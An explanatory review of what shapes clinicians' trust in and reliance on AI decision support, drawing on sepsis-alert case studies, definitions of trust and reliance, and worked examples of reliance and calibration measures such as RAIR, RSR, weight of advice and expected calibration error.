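# What makes clinicians trust and rely on AI decision support: the tool, the user and the setting

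## What trust, reliance, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" mean

AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, alert or recommendation about a patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Hospitals use it to read images, watch for patients who are getting worse and advise on treatment. Its benefit depends on how clinicians respond to its output. Sound advice doesn't help if a doctor ignores it, and a doctor who follows bad advice may cause harm they would have avoided without the software. Engineers, psychologists and physicians have studied what makes clinicians trust these tools and act on them, but they have used the same few words in different senses.

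Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes an elderly woman who arrived by ambulance at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The nurse in charge acted on the flag and told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He refused because her kidneys were not keeping up and he feared that a large volume of fluid would end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding volume. In Euronews' account, *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the patient received a slow infusion of fluids, but the physician still stepped in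 before Hart gave the large dose.

The nurses' responses to the alert may not show whether they trusted the AI. The charge nurse followed the alert, but following a protocol takes no particular faith in the software. Hart dismissed it, but his objection was to the treatment that the protocol attached to it. The alert itself may well have been correct, since whether the woman had sepsis is not in either account.

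### The main forms of decision support

Sepsis flags are risk alerts. At Duke University Hospital, Sepsis Watch recalculates each emergency patient's chance of meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours, and it does this every hour. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how a nurse on the rapid response team sees the high-risk patients as coloured cards on a tablet, reviews their charts and phones the emergency physician. A similar model at UC San Diego, COMPOSER, sends its alert to emergency department nurses, who choose a reply from a menu. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that over half of the replies were "Will Notify MD Immediately". Other nurses picked "No Infection Suspected", so the menu routinely records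 the same kind of split as the one between Hart and the charge nurse.

Image reading is another common form. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant with AI advice. Treatment advice has the longest history of these forms. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) trace it back to rule-based programs that checked for drug interactions or helped with dosing, and note that AI now also supports treatment planning.

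In the newest form, clinicians consult a language model. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets them ask questions about a patient's medical record in ordinary language, and Scientific American quotes a physician whose team used it to find buried information that settled a cancer diagnosis. The same article mentions a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions. The pilot falls outside decision support as defined above to the extent that no clinician makes the decision.

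### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Much of the medical literature has adopted the definition of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of machines. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the person's subsequent use of the agent's output in a decision.

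Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A nurse might believe that last month's alerts were mostly right, feel confident in the tool as a result, and intend to act on the next alert, but whether they do may depend on how many other patients need attention. Workload and the nurse's confidence in their own judgement affect this process. Lee and See keep the steps separate because a researcher who defines trust as behaviour will attribute effects of workload to trust.

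The other widely cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, reconciles them by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. This explains how someone can sincerely call a tool trustworthy and still decline to use it when the stakes are higher.

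Clinicians sometimes have to rely on a tool they don't trust. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, and that his colleagues have trouble trusting them. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, so the alerts determine where nurses go and whom they examine, whatever the nurses think of them. The hospital's owner, Kaiser Permanente, responds that it tests its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams. Clinicians can also trust a tool and be unable to use it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. At Duke, a rapid response nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that an emergency physician running a resuscitation might be out of reach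 for an hour or two. During that time, even a physician who thinks highly of Sepsis Watch cannot act on its output. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer trust from a log of clicks, or behavior from a questionnaire about trust.

Trustworthiness is distinct from both trust and reliance. It is the tool's actual ability to do what people rely on it to do, whatever anyone believes. People can judge it differently even when the tool stays the same. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) gives the example of two people who may well reach different verdicts on the same system because one judges it from personal experience and the other from a certification label.

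Some philosophers think we shouldn't speak of trusting an AI tool at all. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* sets out the view that trusting someone means being ready to feel betrayed by them, and that only an accountable person can betray us. On this view, trust in a tool is a figure of speech for trust in its makers or users. The objection has some force when we ask who should answer for a bad outcome. It matters less for explaining behaviour, because a nurse's expectation that an alert will help can vary in strength and affect what the nurse does, whether or not it counts as trust in the full moral sense.

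### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

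Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that these alarms often occur because designers ignore how rare the condition is. If 20 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and a tool catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980, it produces 98 false alarms and 18 true ones. Fewer than one alert in six is right, so a nurse who starts to doubt the alerts is responding sensibly to what they see.

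Parasuraman and Riley also described a category that people tend to forget, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. A protocol that turns a sepsis flag straight into an order for fluids, with no step for checking kidney function, seems to be an example.

Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice, so more reliance is not in itself an improvement. The best-known form of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. It causes errors of commission, such as giving a treatment because an alert prompted it, even though the patient's signs point against it. Psychologists usually group these with errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.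 *MDEF-AI*, a recent framework for evaluating clinical decision support, contrasts automation bias with the opposite failure, the systematic dismissal of a tool's advice.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and noted that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. For instance, *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* uses "overtrust" for a behaviour, relying on AI when it is incorrect, whereas Lee and See use it for an attitude, trust that exceeds what the system can do.

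"Calibration" is similarly ambiguous. Lee and See use it for the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Statisticians use it for the agreement between a tool's stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. It is safest to use the word only in the statistical sense.

Lee and See add two properties of well-placed trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in a system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in how well the system works barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A nurse with highly specific trust might take a sepsis alert seriously in most patients but still check the history of anyone on dialysis before acting on the protocol.

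### Tool properties and extrinsic determinants

Wong and colleagues sort the influences on trust and reliance into attributes of the AI system, characteristics of the user, and the context. Two categories are enough for most purposes. Intrinsic determinants are properties of the tool, such as its accuracy, its calibration and the form of its output. Extrinsic determinants are all the other influences, which come from the user, the situation or the institution.

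Research on sepsis alerts has found examples of nearly all of them. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, lists several complaints about the tools themselves. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, an interview study in England, has more on the people who use them.

| Determinant | Kind | Clinical example | Source |
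|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Intrinsic | Frequent false positives give some staff a reason not to trust sepsis alerts | *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* |
| Handling of uncertainty | Intrinsic | COMPOSER labels a patient unlike its training cases "indeterminate" | Boussina and colleagues |
| Form of the output | Intrinsic | A chest sensor signals that vital signs have changed, without specifics | Scientific American |
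| User | Extrinsic | New and less experienced staff may find sepsis alerts especially helpful | *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts* |
| Situation | Extrinsic | Calls about alerts interrupt emergency physicians at random moments | Sandhu and colleagues |
| Institution | Extrinsic | A protocol ties a large dose of fluids to the sepsis flag | Euronews |

The interviews at Duke show why the second group deserves attention. The rapid response nurses spoke well of Sepsis Watch's accuracy, while the emergency physicians trusted the same model less, so something other than the software must account for the difference. It is hard to say what, because Sandhu and colleagues interviewed only 15 people, and the nurses and physicians differed in several ways at once. The nurses had extensive in-person training, while the physicians heard about the program in faculty meetings and by email. The nurses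 also received data on the program's success, and three of the eight had helped to develop it, compared with one of the seven physicians. The phone calls, meanwhile, interrupted the physicians' work.

The two kinds are not perfectly separate, either. The false-alarm arithmetic above depends on how common sepsis is among the hospital's patients. Accuracy can also vary from place to place. Boussina and colleagues report that researchers at the University of Michigan found a widely used sepsis score performed substantially worse at their hospital than its vendor, Epic, had reported. Calling accuracy a property of the tool is fine as shorthand, as long as one also asks where it was measured.

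*Trust in AI* (Benda, Novak and colleagues, 2021), a perspective article with no new data, builds this point into its account of what clinicians' trust should rest on. It argues that trust should be appropriate to the tool's purpose, its process for making recommendations and its performance in the given context. Benda and colleagues think that raising trust is the wrong target, although it was a natural response when people often named trust as an obstacle to getting AI into clinics.

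The terms performance, process and purpose come from research on automation. Lee and See define performance as what the automation does and how reliably, process as how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, and purpose as why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. They also cite research on trust between people, which found that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

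The complaints about Sepsis Watch fit these headings fairly well. On performance, one physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from the Sepsis Watch team. On process, another had noticed that a call came about an hour after every order for blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood. A doctor learns little from an alert triggered by their own suspicion, so this physician had a good reason to discount some alerts. On purpose, a nurse explained that some physicians saw stable vital signs and concluded that there was nothing to treat, although the system was meant to catch patients before they became unstable. Those physicians had mistaken a prediction for a diagnosis. All of these physicians could have received the same low score on a questionnaire that asked only "how much do you trust Sepsis Watch?"

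### Jacovi's "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), a well-known computer science paper, uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with the one used here. It applies the words to kinds of trust, according to the evidence the trust comes from.

In Jacovi's terms, intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning. In the paper's analogy, a doctor seems more trustworthy for citing respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of how the model behaves, as when a doctor earns confidence through a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, a record of real use or a set of test cases. It is only as good as the evaluation, so the test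 cases have to resemble those the user will meet.

The tested accuracy of a sepsis model is an intrinsic determinant, because it is a property of the tool, but it is a source of extrinsic trust in Jacovi's sense, because the user learns of it through evaluation. Conversely, the user's knowledge is an extrinsic determinant, but intrinsic trust in Jacovi's sense is impossible without it. According to the paper, a layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust from even the simplest decision tree for an expert task, because they don't know what sound reasoning about that task would look like. A hospital policy that compels nurses to check every alert has no place in Jacovi's scheme, because it changes what people do without giving them evidence about the model.

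Two other ideas from the paper are useful whether or not one accepts its labels. The first is that trust is always trust in something specific, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. In the Nevada case, "this patient may have sepsis" is one contract and "this patient can safely take a large volume of fluid" is another. A model might be trustworthy for the first without having been tested for the second. Even "trust that the model is correct" needs to be more specific. Suppose a model that gives yes-or-no answers is right for 90 per cent of younger patients and 10 per cent of older ones, with equal numbers of each. It is right only half the time overall, but a clinician who knows the pattern can follow it for younger patients, do the opposite for older ones, and be right 90 per cent of the time. Jacovi and colleagues argue that users need access to the pattern that separates the model's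 correct cases from its incorrect ones.

The second idea is a test of whether trust is warranted, meaning that the model's trustworthiness causes it. A researcher would measure users' trust, make the model worse or better or replace it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues give trust in an attractive interface as an example that fails the test. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but if users trust a tool because of its interface, making the model worse will not reduce their trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. By the same logic, distrust can be warranted, and it is desirable when a model cannot do its job.

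The test is clear in principle but hard to apply on a ward, because trust can follow a change in the model only if users can notice the change. A nurse who gets every flagged patient treated early will seldom learn which of them would have developed sepsis without treatment. Sandhu and colleagues report that several physicians at Duke asked for this sort of feedback, including the cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. If trust stays the same after a model gets worse, the reason might therefore be that users don't know about the change, rather than that an attractive interface has swayed them.

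Warranted trust also does not guarantee appropriate reliance. A radiologist may have good reason to trust a model with an excellent record, yet make a mistake by following it on one of the few scans it gets wrong. Detecting such mistakes requires checking, case by case, whether the advice was right and what the clinician did with it, so Küper and colleagues counted separately how often their dermatologists rightly relied on the AI and how often they rightly relied on their own judgment.

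## How appropriate reliance is measured

To judge whether a clinician relied on advice appropriately, a researcher has to know what the clinician would have concluded without it. Most experiments ask for that conclusion before showing the advice. This design comes from psychological research on how people take advice from one another. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor only offers an opinion. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a version of this design, though nearly all of them recruited lay people.

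### The judge-then-advise experiment

In a clinical version, a radiologist might read scans for cancer. Each case has four steps:

1. The radiologist studies the scan alone and records a diagnosis.
2. The software shows its own diagnosis.
3. The radiologist records a final diagnosis, which may be the same as the first.
4. The researcher compares all three with a reference diagnosis, such as a biopsy result, that the radiologist has not seen.

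Measuring appropriate reliance requires cases on which the AI is wrong, and a good tool produces few of them. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ran an online experiment in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86 per cent accurate, but to get enough wrong advice to study, the researchers picked 16 reviews on which it was right only half the time. Participants therefore saw a much less accurate AI than the one the researchers had built, and anyone who noticed had good reason to become warier. Participants got no feedback during the main task, which presumably made the lower accuracy harder to notice.

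### Why trust scores and agreement rates fall short

Questionnaires measure reliance imperfectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, so differences in the questionnaire scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

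Even a better trust questionnaire would not measure appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its correct advice but less likely to resist its wrong advice. Both effects were small, but the first improves decisions and the second worsens them, so a higher trust score could go with better or worse decisions depending on how often the AI is right.

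The agreement fraction is a behavioural measure: the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It includes cases in which the person had already reached the same answer, so it will be high when the person and the AI are both competent, even if the advice has no influence. The switch fraction avoids this problem by measuring how often the person switches to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing. Neither measure accounts for whether the person or the AI was right.

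### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two fractions that take this into account. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice

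RSR = cases in which the person kept the correct answer ÷ all cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice

Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because when all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a later experiment, adopted both measures and restricted them to disagreements for the same reason. Küper and colleagues also used them in their study of dermatologists.

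Suppose a clinician makes 200 yes-or-no diagnoses. The clinician's first judgement is wrong in 40 cases, and the AI is right in 30 of those. The first judgement is right in the other 160, and the AI is wrong in 20 of those. The clinician and the AI therefore disagree in 50 cases, which can end in four ways.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
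| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 5 |

RAIR is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent, and RSR is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. This clinician is fairly good at resisting bad advice but rather poor at accepting good advice. Both numbers are needed because someone who always switches gets a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and someone who never switches gets the reverse.

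The advice corrected 12 errors and introduced 5, so correct diagnoses rose from 160 to 167 and accuracy from 80 to 83.5 per cent. The AI alone would have got 170 right, or 85 per cent. Someone who always sided with whichever of the two was right would have reached 190, or 95 per cent, because both were wrong in only 10 cases.

The switch fraction is 17 out of 50, or 34 per cent. A second clinician might make the same first judgements and also switch 17 times, but accept correct advice only twice and wrong advice 15 times. The switch and agreement fractions would be the same, but accuracy would fall to 73.5 per cent, well below what this clinician would have achieved without AI.

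Schemmer and colleagues go further and call reliance appropriate only if the person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. To beat the AI, the clinician has to get more cases right by rejecting wrong advice than they get wrong by rejecting correct advice. Here they get 15 right and 18 wrong in these ways, so they diagnose three fewer cases correctly than the AI. By this definition the clinician's reliance was not appropriate, even though it improved the diagnoses. The definition seems too strict for a hospital that will not let software diagnose alone, where the first question is whether clinicians do better with the tool than without it. The comparison with the AI is still useful for measuring how much correct advice clinicians reject.

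Published rates of "over-reliance" need to be compared with care, because researchers use different denominators and the same behaviour can produce different rates. The clinician switched from a correct first judgement to wrong advice in five of 20 cases, which is 25 per cent. An older approach divides the 15 wrong final answers by all 30 cases of wrong advice, giving 50 per cent, although in 10 of those 15 cases the clinician had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis list a third version, which divides the five switches by all 50 disagreements and gives 10 per cent.

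### Weight of advice for numerical judgements

Many clinical judgements are numbers, such as a patient's chance of surviving the next two weeks. A clinician can then move part of the way towards the advice, and researchers measure how far:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first says 60 per cent, the tool says 80 and the doctor settles on 70, the weight given to the advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of zero means the doctor ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it completely. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers drop those cases. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the size of the revision as a continuous measure of trust, though it measures reliance.

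*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) used the measure with 283 palliative care professionals, who estimated the two-week survival of five patients with advanced cancer. Everyone received the same advice from a prognostic algorithm, but only half were told its true source. The other half believed it came from a clinician in another profession. The average weight was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the supposed colleague, even though the researchers had told the first group that the algorithm was only about as accurate as a doctor or nurse. The measure works well for detecting how much advice influences people, but it can't show whether those who changed their estimates more ended up with more accurate ones.

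There is also no single correct weight of advice to compare a measurement with. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found that people moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. They regard moving about halfway as rational, because averaging two independent estimates usually cancels some of the error, but that makes most sense if the two estimates are about equally good.

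In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images with an average error of 23.5 days, compared with 9.4 days for the model. When the clinicians saw the model's predictions, they gave them an average weight of 0.65, and their error fell to 15.7 days. That weight was probably too low given how much more accurate the model was, though it would have been rather high if the model and clinicians had been equally accurate. Nicolson and colleagues were surprised that the clinicians did not defer more. Reliance also varied widely between clinicians. Two of the ten agreed with the model every time, while another did so in fewer than a third of cases.

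Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether reliance was appropriate. They counted it as appropriate if the clinician relied on the model when its estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, or did not rely on it when its estimate was further away. Reliance was appropriate for about 66 per cent of estimates when clinicians saw only the predictions.

A clinician's estimate can improve even when the test classes their reliance on the model as unjustified. Suppose the true age is 200 days, the clinician estimates 195 and the model estimates 208. Relying on the model counts as over-reliance because its estimate is further from the truth. But a clinician who then revises their estimate to 204 is off by four days instead of five.

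### Separating the amount of reliance from the choice of cases

Clinicians can misuse AI advice by taking it too often, too rarely, or about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. RAIR and RSR don't separate these problems, which may need different remedies. Telling clinicians how accurate the tool is might correct how often they take its advice, but to choose the right cases they need some sign of when the tool is likely to fail.

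*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they judge when to follow it. It compares them with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the human's first judgement and the AI's advice, knows how often each tends to be right in cases like this one, and picks whichever has the better expected result. The rational decision-maker's score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is better. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI.

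Guo and colleagues calculate a third score, for a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did but can choose the best cases in which to do so. The benchmark minus this score is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI too much or too little overall. This score minus the real person's score is the discrimination loss, caused by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline so that they can compare experiments.

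The first clinician, who switched in 17 of the 50 disagreements, scored 83.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for perfect choice. Anyone who switched only 17 times could correct at most 17 errors, which would give 177 correct diagnoses, or 88.5 per cent. So 6.5 points of the 11.5-point shortfall come from relying on the AI too little, and 5 points from poor discrimination between its right and wrong advice.

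But choosing perfectly requires knowing the answers. Suppose the clinician could tell only which of two kinds of scan each disagreement involved. The AI was right in 15 of 17 disagreements about the first kind and in 15 of 33 about the second. The best available policy is to follow the AI on the first kind and keep their own diagnosis on the second, which gives 173 correct diagnoses, or 86.5 per cent. This policy requires 17 switches, the same number the clinician made. By this standard, the clinician relied on the AI the right amount, and the whole shortfall of 3 points comes from switching in the wrong cases.

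The choice of benchmark can therefore reverse the conclusion, and making that choice is the hardest part of the method. Guo and colleagues use always choosing correctly in hindsight as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, work out the best policy for each group and test it on held-back cases. If the groups are too small, the policy fits chance results.

A reanalysis in the same paper shows why the separation matters. In an earlier experiment, people answered law school admission questions with AI advice, and the original researchers suspected that over-reliance had stopped explanations from helping. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

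Their method also lets a researcher count a missed cancer as worse than an unnecessary biopsy, whereas RAIR and RSR weight every error equally. None of the three experiments in the 2024 paper was clinical, but *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to chest X-rays.

### What each measure assumes

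| Measure | Needs a known right answer | Needs a recorded first judgement | Treats advice as accepted or rejected whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | No | No | Yes |
| RAIR and RSR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight of advice | No | Yes | No, but the advice must be a number |
| Guo and colleagues' losses | Yes, and a value for each outcome | Yes | Yes |

A biopsy can often supply the right answer, but sepsis alerts are harder to score because early treatment can hide whether they were right. Mistakes in the reference diagnosis also affect the results. If it were wrong in two of the five cases in which the first clinician seemed to give way to bad advice, their RSR would rise to 15 out of 18, or 83 per cent, and their RAIR would rise as well.

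Recording a first judgement changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and they suspect this contributed to the low RAIR in their own experiment, which was about 30 per cent among people who saw advice without explanations. On a ward, an alert may arrive before anyone has formed a view of the patient, so there is no first judgement to compare with the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that a model trained on unaided decisions could predict what that judgement would have been, but this would also be an approximation.

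The last assumption fits a benign-or-malignant label better than it fits most other advice. A doctor can accept a tool's diagnosis but change the dose it recommends, or take one useful fact from a language model's answer and ignore the rest. For this reason, some critics object to treating reliance as yes-or-no at all. Raees and Papangelis add that a language model's answers often have no single correct version to be scored against.

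## The view that trust should follow tested performance

One view holds that clinicians should trust a tool to the extent that tests show it works, and that hospitals should worry about the tool before they worry about its users. The quality of the advice also comes first when judging reliance, because nobody can tell whether a clinician relied on advice appropriately without knowing whether the advice was right.

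The main argument for this view is that trusting an unreliable tool is dangerous, whoever the user is. Training sessions, a clear interface or a colleague's endorsement can raise trust in a sepsis alert without making it more accurate. Whether the extra trust helps or harms patients depends on how well the alert performs, so a hospital that hasn't tested the alert doesn't know which to expect.

Institutions can also measure performance, demand it from vendors and monitor it. Individual clinicians are badly placed to do this. Suppose a doctor handles 20 alerts in a month. A tool whose alerts are right 12 per cent of the time would flag two or three real cases, and one whose alerts are right 25 per cent of the time would flag about five. Luck can easily hide that difference, but a hospital that logs several thousand alerts can tell the tools apart without difficulty. Regulators can ask for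 evidence too. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) describes the approval of a warning system from Johns Hopkins University, which several US health systems had used since 2023. According to the university, the system had cut deaths by nearly 20 per cent.

This is a claim about what trust should rest on, so it could be correct even if clinicians actually trust tools for quite different reasons.

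### Discrimination and calibration

"Performance" covers at least discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a tool separates patients who will have a condition from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, explain as the probability that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0.5. Calibration, in the statistical sense, is whether the tool's stated probabilities match how often the condition occurs.

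Suppose a model sorts 100 patients into two groups. It gives 80 of them a 10 per cent risk of sepsis, and 12 of these (15 per cent) develop it. It gives the other 20 a 70 per cent risk, and 10 of these (50 per cent) develop it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = (80/100 × 5 points) + (20/100 × 20 points) = 4 + 4 = 8 percentage points

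The model predicted 8 + 14 = 22 cases in total, and 22 occurred, but a doctor who relies on its figures will underestimate the risk in the first group and overestimate it in the second. If an analyst put all 100 patients into a single group, the ECE would be zero, so the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the predictions.

The same model has an AUROC of about 0.66, counting ties as half. Changing its two outputs to 15 and 50 per cent would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would still be in the same order. A model that gave everyone a 22 per cent risk would also have an ECE of zero, but would be useless for deciding whom to examine first. Poor calibration is therefore often easier to repair than poor discrimination, and good calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful.

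### Kelly's three promises

Kelly (2026) turns the performance view into a procedure in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*. Kelly uses "extrinsic trust" roughly in Jacovi's sense, to mean trust that comes from evidence of how a model behaves. Kelly accepts that clinicians are more willing to engage with a tool whose output they can interpret, but argues that evidence of performance should decide whether a hospital deploys it. The "contract" is a professional agreement about what the tool must do and what happens if it fails, though the agreement doesn't settle legal liability.

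The contract contains three promises. The reliability promise is that the tool's probabilities match outcomes in the setting where clinicians will use it. The scope and equity promise is that the developer states which patients the tool is for and shows that it works across the relevant subgroups. Each subgroup needs separate figures because errors can cancel out in the overall result. If a model gives two equally large groups a 30 per cent risk, and 20 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other fall ill, it is perfectly calibrated overall but off by ten percentage points in each group. The shift and uncertainty promise is that the tool will flag cases that differ from its training data and pass them to a human when appropriate.

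| Promise | Evidence | Breach | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Sensitivity, AUROC and similar measures; calibration error; a plot of predicted against observed risk | Performance or calibration moves materially away from the validated baseline | Recalibrate or retrain, investigate the cause, possibly suspend |
| Scope and equity | The same performance measures for each subgroup; calibration plots by group | A subgroup's results move materially away from the baseline | Analyse the subgroup, recalibrate, exclude it from the stated scope, possibly suspend |
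| Shift and uncertainty | Predictive entropy or the rate of abstention; negative log-likelihood | Uncertainty measures move materially away from the baseline | Retrain on new data, verify again, revise the documentation, possibly suspend |

For every promise, the vendor or developer produces the evidence, and the health system's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it each year and whenever the model or the mix of patients changes. The vendor also supplies a model card, a structured label that lists the intended patients, inputs and workflow assumptions. Kelly matches the promises to existing rules, including the European Union AI Act's requirements on accuracy, representative data and monitoring after a product goes on sale.

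Entropy is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, and it can be calculated before the outcome is known. Negative log-likelihood, the other measure of uncertainty, penalises a model for giving a low probability to what then happened. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the true outcome a probability of 90 per cent, and 2.3 if the probability was 10 per cent. Because negative log-likelihood requires the true outcome, it suits a later audit better than a decision about whether to abstain on the current patient.

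Kelly's example is PrISM, a prototype that Kelly helped to develop for screening referrals to Denmark's online mental health service, using data from 1,068 patients. Its calibration error was 4.1 per cent, measured with a version of ECE for more than two categories. As the input data became noisier, its accuracy stayed fairly constant while its negative log-likelihood rose, which Kelly reads as an appropriate loss of confidence. Kelly suggests that such a tool might abstain whenever its uncertainty exceeds the 95th percentile of the validation cases, which would be about one case in 20 at first. If the rate rose to three in 20, staff would know that the patients or the data had changed, possibly months before they had enough outcomes to check the tool's accuracy.

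The example shows that a hospital could calculate these measures, but not that doing so would lead clinicians to rely on the tool more appropriately. The contract's breach conditions compare a tool with its own baseline, so a tool that was poor at deployment and stays equally poor does not breach it. The contract's usefulness therefore depends largely on someone at the hospital judging, before deployment, whether the baseline is good enough. Kelly acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted threshold, and suggests a statistically significant rise in calibration error as one possible definition of a breach. But a trivial rise can be statistically significant in a very large hospital, and a serious rise may not be in a small one.

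### How much of performance belongs to the tool

In the earlier false-alarm example, 2 per cent of patients had sepsis and about 16 per cent of the imaginary tool's alerts were right. The tool's sensitivity (the share of patients with sepsis that it flags) and specificity (the share of other patients that it does not flag) were both 90 per cent. On a ward where 20 per cent of patients have sepsis, the same tool would flag 180 of 200 septic patients and 80 of 800 others. About 69 per cent of its alerts would then be right, so a nurse on that ward would have much better reason to trust an alert.

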